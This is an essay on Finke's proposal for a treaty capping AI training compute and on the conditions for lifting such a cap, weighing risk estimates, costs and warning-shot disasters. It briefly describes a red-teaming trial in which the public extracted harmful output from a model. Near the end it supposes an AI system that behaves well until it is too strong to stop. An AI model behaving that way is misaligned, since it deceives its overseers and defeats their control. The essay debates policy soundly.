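In his July 2026 paper, Finke imagines a treaty between China and the NATO states that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He expects the signatories to eventually want to raise the cap, and asks what condition should allow it. He found little guidance in the treaties he examined, on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons and the environment, because none states a condition under which its purpose would be complete and the treaty would lapse. They mostly set out how a single state can leave.

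He judges each possible condition by whether it tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves governments, and whether it has worked before. These are some of his ratings:

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
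| Safety research and other preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Governments create a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the conflict between them is real. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but that is no evidence that AI has become safe. The absence of incidents is not much better evidence, because the cap may have prevented them. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose.

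An obvious way to measure safety directly is to ask a council of experts for a single figure, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction over the next 25 years. Governments would compare the figure with the treaty in place and without it, and end the treaty once it no longer made much difference. (The paper states this test the wrong way round, with the treaty ending if it substantially lowers the risk.)

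Finke doubts that governments would accept the council's answer. One government might care most about unemployment and another about rogue systems, and a single number for extinction risk would leave out unemployment. The signatories might also all be more cautious than the council, or all less cautious. A government that expects to be bound by a number it disagrees with will be reluctant to sign.

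The forecasting surveys are another reason for doubt. Their results depended heavily on who answered and how the question was asked, so whoever chose the council's members and wrote its question would largely determine the result.

Finke suggests it would be better to ask the council whether developers have solved specific problems. For example, researchers might prove mathematically that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, or learn to explain its outputs from the concepts it uses internally. Governments could also require a system to withstand people who try to make it misbehave, but they would have to write that requirement carefully. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to draw harmful output from a model on ten set tasks, and none succeeded on all ten. When the trial was open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty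 that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

Finke does not choose among these conditions. He recommends a five-year treaty that would set up an organisation to propose the conditions during that time. If governments couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He bases the four months on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, to give the signatories time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

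The design handles disagreement about when to end the limits better than disagreement about whether to adopt them. Finke assumes that the signatories already regard AI as comparable in danger to nuclear war in the 1960s. That is a large assumption for 2026, when the US president calls the technology "almost completely good". The deadline also favours the sceptics, because a government that wants the limits gone need only reject every condition until the five years are up. The treaty could instead keep the limits until governments agree to relax them, but then a sceptical government would probably never join.

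### Too weak, too costly or too late

Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent will find most of these measures far too weak. If notification and joint testing together removed a twentieth of the risk, 19 per cent would remain. Neither a hotline nor a rule about who may order a missile strike stops anyone from building a more capable system. Altman and Brockman think that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. If they are right, only a limit on capability would help.

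A sceptic, by contrast, would object that tests, audits and waiting periods are easier for a giant company to bear than for a small one, and could leave AI in the hands of the few firms that can afford them. A cap on computing power could cost much more. If advanced AI would add half a percentage point to economic growth each year and a cap prevented all of it, the economy would be about 2.5 per cent smaller after five years than without the cap. Patients would also wait longer for any medicines AI might have helped to find.

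The two complaints apply to different measures. Notification is so small a burden that the sceptic's objection carries little weight, while the worried side wants a cap on computing power. Governments could adopt the less burdensome measures now and set triggers for stricter ones. The worried side should still be wary of this, because a modest agreement can use up the political will for a stronger one. The partial test ban of 1963 may have weakened support for a complete ban, since it removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public.

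A disaster large enough to convince everyone might be one from which nobody recovers. Liao expects fatal mistakes by military AI to recur until a catastrophic one forces governments to think again. Whether they would get that chance depends on how much rarer large AI disasters are than small ones. Suppose that disasters ten times as large are ten times as rare. If it takes 10,000 deaths to persuade the sceptics, the first disaster to kill that many has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a billion people or more. If it takes 100 million, the chance is one in ten.

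This is reassuring only if AI disasters come in all sizes, as floods and epidemics do and as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If a system behaved well until it was too strong to stop, it would cause no medium-sized disasters, and the incidents of 2026 might be the clearest warnings anyone gets.

Governments can start drafting treaties before they decide between these views. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban within weeks, partly because they could start from the draft that the Soviet Union had rejected a year earlier. Liao says there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or widen a war, and he wants governments to work them out "before paying a terrible price".
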